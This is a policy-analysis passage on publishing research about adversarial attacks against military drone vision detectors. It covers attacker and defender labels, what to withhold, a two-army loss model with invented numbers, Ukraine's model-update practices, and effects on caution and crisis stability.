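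Researchers often write as if defending a model were good in itself. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 91 papers on attacks and defenses from NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. That year the conference required authors to describe the wider impact of their work, and 88 of the 91 papers did. At least two readers classified each paper and discussed any disagreement.

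| What the readers found | Papers |
|---|---|
| Military funding | 32 of 91 |
| Robustness treated as an end in itself | 62 of 88 |
| Attackers assumed to be bad and defenders good | 38 of 88 |
| That assumption rejected | 8 of 88 |
| Security harms mentioned | 23 of 88 |
| No negative impact mentioned | 43 of 88 |

The remaining 42 statements took no clear position on whether attackers are bad. The security harm authors mentioned most often was that someone would misuse a published attack.

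Military funding doesn't show that a paper had a military purpose, and Albert and colleagues don't claim that it does, but they find it notable that researchers rarely discussed how their funding might affect the uses of their work. Albert and colleagues read the statements themselves, and they want more research on attacks that protect people from surveillance. They also had to judge values from short statements. Two thirds of the statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions, so some researchers may not have thought much about the question. The sample covers one conference in one year and provides little evidence about researchers who specialise in aerial images.

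An earlier essay, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), shows why the assumption matters. It quotes DARPA's 2019 statement that machine learning must be safe and impossible to deceive, and objects that DARPA never says whom it should be safe from. Its example is a state that uses facial recognition against peaceful protesters. In technical terms, the protesters in patterned clothing are the attackers, and the state that hardens its cameras is the defender. The essay therefore recommends that companies refuse to harden systems for governments with poor human-rights records.

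The labels "attacker" and "defender" are just as unreliable between armies. In this vocabulary, an invaded country is an attacker when it paints its ambulances or supply trucks to hide them from the invader's drones, and the invader becomes the defender when it retrains the drones to find them. Russia and Ukraine have both used drones with image recognition, so each side plays both roles. A finding that favours "defense" helps whichever side is searching for vehicles, which may be good or bad depending on the war.

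"Attacker" and "defender" also have legal meanings. Kwik instead calls the two sides the "deployer" of an AI system and its "adversary", because their legal status can change with the circumstances. The Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), by the retired British air force lawyer William Boothby, considers a state that interferes with an incoming AI-guided missile. If the state takes complete control and uses the missile to cause damage, there is a strong argument that it has become the attacker. If it only deflects the missile, it probably hasn't. Boothby expects many cases in between to be difficult.

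### What authors could withhold

Researchers can publish a result without releasing everything behind it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing the possible forms of release, since each helps different readers. For vision attacks, the main choices look like this:

| Item withheld | Whom it would hinder most | Main cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Attackers who can't rebuild it from the paper | Fewer people test their defenses against the attack |
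| Finished patterns | Attackers who can only copy | Fewer examples for training and testing |
| Images of military vehicles | Whoever lacks access to the vehicles | Less material for training detectors |
| Weights of hardened detectors | Attackers who target hardened detectors | Defenders have to train their own |

Code is the most obvious thing to hold back. A skilled team can rebuild it from a good paper, so withholding it would mainly delay weaker armies and amateurs. But it would also make defenses harder to test. Fenaux and colleagues compared only attacks with working public code, so their test would have left out a dangerous attack that lacked it, and the defended models would have looked safer than they were.

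Finished patterns are probably the least useful thing to withhold. They lose much of their effect on newer detectors, so they are of little use to an attacker, and anyone who copies one risks using a pattern that the opponent has already trained against. A defender can use even an outdated pattern as one example among many. There is a stronger case for withholding a newly computed pattern for a detector still in service, at least until the detector's owner has retrained it.

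An army can photograph its own trucks whenever it likes, but an opponent training a detector to find them may struggle to collect enough pictures. Kwik notes that labelled pictures of dogs are plentiful while those of infantry fighting vehicles are rare, and cites the Red Cross's concern that good data for armed conflict is scarce. Withholding images of military vehicles would therefore hurt the side searching for them more than the side hiding them. The exception is a collection that the searching army has used to train its own detector, because those exact images would help the hiding side build a close substitute. Keeping the searching army's choice of training data secret would be safer than having everyone stop publishing images.

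The effect of publishing a model's weights is the hardest to judge. A public hardened detector would let a poorly funded army skip an expensive stage of training, but experiments by Fenaux and colleagues suggest that it would also give attackers a better substitute model for developing attacks. Their results come from classifiers and altered image files, so the effect may be smaller for printed patches. An army that can afford to harden its own detector would do better to do so privately, but a poorer army would have to choose between a public hardened model and an unhardened one.

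Researchers haven't settled on a common practice for publishing attacks. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and vision models, notes that some papers release their code, some delay it and some explain how they warned the affected companies. It takes no side but favors a more uniform norm. It defends its own catalogue by arguing that the attacks are already public, and that a clear map helps defenders more than adversaries who would read several dozen papers anyway. This is reasonable for the most determined adversaries, but less capable ones, who wouldn't have read those papers, benefit from a clear map as much as defenders do.

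*Adversarial Camouflage* describes its method but withholds its collection of real painted faces because of an ethics panel's decision, and its collection of computer-generated faces to reduce misuse. Since readers can generate new faces with the method, withholding the collections probably protects the participants' privacy more than it stops anyone from evading a camera.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of security research on language software, found that misuse was the harm researchers mentioned most often, in 37% of the works, but that most papers treated it as an afterthought or ignored it. The survey recommends that researchers consider harm throughout a project and suggests asking whether anything they create could have a military application. The answer is always yes for a pattern that hides vehicles from the air, so the question doesn't help researchers decide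 which papers to publish in full and which need more care.

One compromise, used in computer security, is for the researcher to warn the software's maker privately and publish once a fix is ready. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* recommends something similar for attacks that work on commercial systems. With military detectors, it is unclear whom to warn. The developers of a public detector such as YOLO can't update the copies that armies have retrained in secret, and may not know which armies have one. A researcher could warn their own defence ministry, but that would give the ministry both time to harden its own drones and a way to hide from other countries' drones.

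## Who gains when two rival militaries read the same papers?

Two armies that read the same attack paper can each repaint their trucks to fool the other's detector, and each then has to harden its own detector. Publication may give one army an advantage, and separately it may change how well both armies' detectors work. If both become equally worse at finding trucks, neither has gained on the other, but both know less about what is in front of them. If both use the paper to train models that cope better with unusual paint of any kind, both detectors could improve while the balance stays the same.

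### A model with two armies

An army's loss from a new attack depends on how much it relies on vision software and how long its detector stays vulnerable:

$$L = r \times \bar{q}$$

Here *r* is reliance, the share of the army's search for vehicles that it leaves to the software, and *q̄* is the average rise over the period in the chance that the detector is fooled.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Army A has a reliance of 0.6 and army B 0.3. A paper describes a new attack, and both armies start using it at once. It adds 0.20 to the chance that a detector misses a vehicle until the detector's owner hardens it, and 0.05 after that. A hardens its detector after one month and B after six. Over 12 months, the losses are:

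$$L_A = 0.6 \times \frac{1(0.20) + 11(0.05)}{12} = 0.6 \times 0.0625 = 0.0375$$

$$L_B = 0.3 \times \frac{6(0.20) + 6(0.05)}{12} = 0.3 \times 0.125 = 0.0375$$

Each army misses almost four more vehicles in every hundred. A relies on the software twice as much, but its faster updating makes up for that exactly. Other delays give different results:

| Months until hardening | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
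| A one, B six | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |
| Both one | 0.0375 | 0.0188 |
| Both three | 0.0525 | 0.0263 |
| Both six | 0.0750 | 0.0375 |
| Neither hardens that year | 0.1200 | 0.0600 |

When the delays are equal, A loses twice as much as B, so publication favours B. If A takes *a* months to harden and B takes *b*, their losses are equal when *b* = 2*a* + 4. If B hardens in less than four months, A loses more even if A hardens on the first day, because A still loses twice as much as B from the remaining 0.05 for the rest of the year.

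A would therefore gain more from hardening more thoroughly than from hardening sooner. Eliminating its one-month delay would lower its loss from 0.0375 to 0.03. Keeping the delay but removing the weakness completely would lower the loss to 0.01.

The example also assumes that neither army would have found the attack without the paper. Suppose instead that B would have discovered it in secret, and that A would have needed nine months to notice and harden its software. Without publication, A would then lose 0.0975 and B would lose nothing. Publication would reduce A's loss by 0.06 and increase B's by 0.0375, so an army that relies heavily on vision software can be better off when an attack on that software is public.

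### People, other sensors and new patterns

The model leaves out other sensors, such as radar, and people who look at more than the software's alarms. Both can find trucks that the detector misses, so the real loss is probably smaller than in the model.

New attacks made in response to hardening have the opposite effect. If B changes its pattern every three months and A hardens one month after each change, A's average rise is 0.10 and its loss is 0.06. If B changed its pattern every month, A's detector would never recover and the loss would be 0.12, but few armies could repaint their trucks that often. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an opponent would keep repainting a very large pattern if the defender could spot each version within a few days.

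The attacker's delay matters too. If B needs two months to paint its trucks and A hardens its detector in one, A never suffers the full 0.20. This is the main benefit of an early warning, but A gets it only if someone there reads the paper and tests the attack on A's own detector.

### Wartime radar

In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues compare military AI with radio and radar in the Second World War, when the Allied and Axis powers kept finding ways to defeat each other's devices. Drawing on a history by Alfred Price, they conclude that an army had to quickly recognize when the enemy had defeated a device, withdraw it, and issue a replacement.

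They fit this into the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, a description of decisions in combat by the military strategist John Boyd:

| Stage | What the army does | Time, as RAND estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Notices that something is defeating its AI | Highly variable |
| Decide | Develops a software fix or new procedures | Days to weeks |
| Act | Distributes the software | Hours |
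| Act | Trains its people | Weeks |

The delay in the two-army example is the sum of these stages. B might go five of its six months without noticing anything, then spend one month on the work. In that case, B would gain little from hiring more engineers and much more from checking a random sample of footage by hand. Zhang and colleagues also suggest statistical alerts and staff who watch for patterns in the software's failures.

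Radar is an imperfect comparison. Jamming often fills a radar screen with noise, so the operator knows that something is wrong, whereas when a detector misses a truck, the operator sees no sign of the error. But replacing a radar set meant building new equipment, while most fixes for a detector are software changes.

An army that suspects a problem with its detector can tell its analysts to rely less on the software while the engineers work on it. This is an easy equivalent to withdrawing a defeated device, and it lowers *r* before anyone has a fix.

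### How fast Ukraine updates its models

No public source appears to specify how often Ukraine updates its drone vision models. The most detailed account is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study for which CSIS, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers. Engineers in Ukraine "frequently retrain" target-recognition models on new combat data because the Russians keep changing their decoys and camouflage. They prefer small models, which run on cheap chips and need fewer images. A defence ministry team called Avengers tests models on a separate set of images, which can include the same tank in different colours, in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

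The study reports that Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Its developers then update every station remotely. Collecting enough photographs of a repainted truck may take longer, because someone has to find the truck first, whereas people nearby can hear an unfamiliar drone.

Estimates of how fast drone technology in general changes range from weeks to months. The Strategist, published by an Australian defence think tank, reported that a new battlefield technology lasted about seven months in 2022 but only four to six weeks by early 2025. The drone expert Samuel Bendett, quoted by CEPA, a think tank on European security, put the cycle of new drones and new defenses at two weeks to three months. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Russia changing its long-range attack drones over weeks. In September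 2026, Maria Berlinska, who runs a Ukrainian drone project, still gave a figure of several months in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*. Defense Daily's commentary *Lessons from Ukraine* recommends updates within 48 to 72 hours, which is advice rather than a measurement.

These figures cover radios, jammers and airframes as well as software, so they are only a rough guide. A vision model could be updated faster than a drone because nobody has to build anything, or more slowly because it needs pictures of the new target. The Kyiv Independent reported that the software guiding small drones over the last stretch to a target had remained fairly simple for over a year, so frequent updates don't necessarily bring large improvements.

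A's one month in the example therefore seems plausible for an army at war. B's six months would be slow in Ukraine, but perhaps not for an army that is at peace or has a slow bureaucracy. The Strategist quotes a Ukrainian whose team waited nine months for approval of a mobile drone workshop, even though the team had written the approval criteria.

Training seems to take less time in Ukraine than the weeks RAND estimates. CSIS reports that operators there can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. But learning to fly such a drone is easier than learning to recognize when its software is failing.

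Berlinska wants Ukrainian engineers to forecast Russian technology six months to a year ahead. Published attacks could help by showing which weaknesses an opponent might exploit, even before the opponent has painted any adversarial patterns.

### Shared papers, private pictures

Armies that read the same papers may have different means of acting on them. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a growing collection of 5 million labelled battlefield frames. Approved Ukrainian companies can train models on it, and partner countries can join, but the ministry excludes companies with owners or managers tied to Russia. An engineer in Moscow can read the same paper on hardening vision models as one in Kyiv but can't use these images.

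Russia has its own battlefield footage, but in June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia still needed a central system to store and analyse such data before it could train its drones systematically. The institute thought Ukraine's existing systems could give Ukraine an advantage. If that is still true, the same paper on hardening is probably more useful to Ukraine than to Russia, because Ukraine can retrain its models sooner.

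The ministry also reports that its software finds 70% of enemy targets in drone video, but it doesn't explain how it counted the targets. If it relied on people to label them, the count would leave out any vehicle that both the people and the software missed. New camouflage that fooled both might therefore leave the 70% figure unchanged.

Reliance is as hard to measure as update speed. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones built that year. In 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* counted more than 70 AI and vision systems already in use for strikes and set a goal of putting such technology on every front-line drone. Many of these systems help a drone navigate or follow a target that a person has chosen, so *r* would stay below 1 even if Ukraine reached that goal.

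An army can also rely on vision software more for some tasks than for others. CSIS found that the Ukrainians still relied mostly on people to identify and log what appears in live drone video. For later analysis, they reserved the software for the footage that people find hardest, such as blurred or high-altitude images, where people are least likely to catch what the software misses.

### Does knowing the weaknesses make armies cautious?

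If both armies know that a painted pattern can fool a detector, each might keep a person in control instead of letting software choose targets, because it would expect the other to exploit the weakness. Ukraine's practice of having a person approve every strike fits this idea.

But there are other reasons for that practice. The Institute for the Study of War reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer still called machine vision "raw" in May 2025, after almost two years of tests. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking onto an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris. Both armies turned to drones that keep a pilot in control through a fibre-optic cable, mainly because jamming doesn't affect the cable and the technology was ready. Ordinary failures like the Lancet's are probably a stronger reason for caution than anything in a research paper.

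Ukraine also aims for more autonomy in the longer term, with people deciding only whether to strike. The incentive is strong because, according to CSIS, autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, largely by letting them continue after jamming cuts their link to the pilot. These figures probably overstate the benefit, since CSIS relied heavily on people who make or use the technology. But even if a pattern on the target took 20 percentage points off the higher rate, the drone would still hit its target far more often than one without the software, so an army that fully understood the weakness could still sensibly accept it.

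Russia provides the clearest evidence against the idea. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them. Russia kept developing the drone even though it caused civilian casualties. The Institute for the Study of War had already described what seems to be the same type in 2025, with reports of 30 to 50 launches a day. *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, adds that in 2026 Russia unveiled another drone, the Geran-4, that finds and strikes targets on its own.

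The example of one country at war doesn't show how every state would act, and Russia might have been even less careful without the research. But the V2U does show that a military can know a system makes mistakes and still not keep a person in control of it.

An army's reason to keep a person in charge of an autonomous drone also depends on the kind of mistake an attack causes. Most published attacks on aerial detectors aim to make them fail to detect real targets, such as a truck painted with stripes. These attacks give an army little reason to keep a person in charge, because each failure loses it only a cheap drone. Attacks that cause false targets give an army that cares who gets hurt a better reason, because a drone that mistakes a bus for a truck may kill the passengers.

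Research on hardening may make armies less cautious. Suppose A trusts its hardened detector enough to raise its reliance on it from 0.6 to 0.8 for the whole year. A's loss in the example then rises from 0.0375 to 0.05, although the detector is no worse.

### Does doubt make a crisis more dangerous?

During a crisis, each state watches for signs that the other is preparing to attack. A state that knows paint can hide vehicles from its software is less reassured by an image with no tanks. It might then mobilize or strike early out of fear.

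An invented example shows how large this effect could be. A government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival has moved tanks to the border. It searches the area and finds nothing. If *p* is its initial estimate and *m* the chance that the search would miss tanks that are there, and if false alarms are rare enough to ignore, the remaining chance is

$$P(\text{tanks} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)}$$

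| Chance that the search misses the tanks | Chance that they are there anyway |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

Before hardening, the new adversarial attack adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a miss. This almost triples the suspicion that remains after a search finds nothing, to 3.2%, but that is still well below the government's estimate before it searched. Even a useless detector would only leave that estimate unchanged. The danger is greater if the government already suspects an attack. With an initial estimate of 50%, the same change raises the remaining suspicion from 9% to 23%.

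A government is also unlikely to rely on one detector for such a decision. It can have people recheck the images, and use radar and intercepted radio messages. Hiding a whole tank force from all of these is far harder than hiding one truck from a camera. Doubt about detectors matters most when a state has cut back its analysts and other sensors because the software seemed good enough.

Doubt about detectors can also make a crisis safer. A state considering a surprise attack on its rival's mobile missile launchers has to find nearly all of them. If it can't trust its detectors to do that, it has less reason to attack, and the rival has less reason to fire first. The effect depends partly on what the pattern hides, though, because hiding tanks near a border makes a surprise attack easier.

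The war in Ukraine can't test these arguments because the two armies are already fighting, so both sides of the debate rely on reasoning. Keeping adversarial attacks secret may not be safer either. A state that doesn't know about an adversarial attack will trust an image that appears to show no forces and stay calm, but it will also be easier to surprise.

False alarms are a more direct risk. A pattern that makes software report missile launchers where there are none could cause a panic. A person who checks the image will usually see the mistake, but only if the state allows time for that check before it responds.
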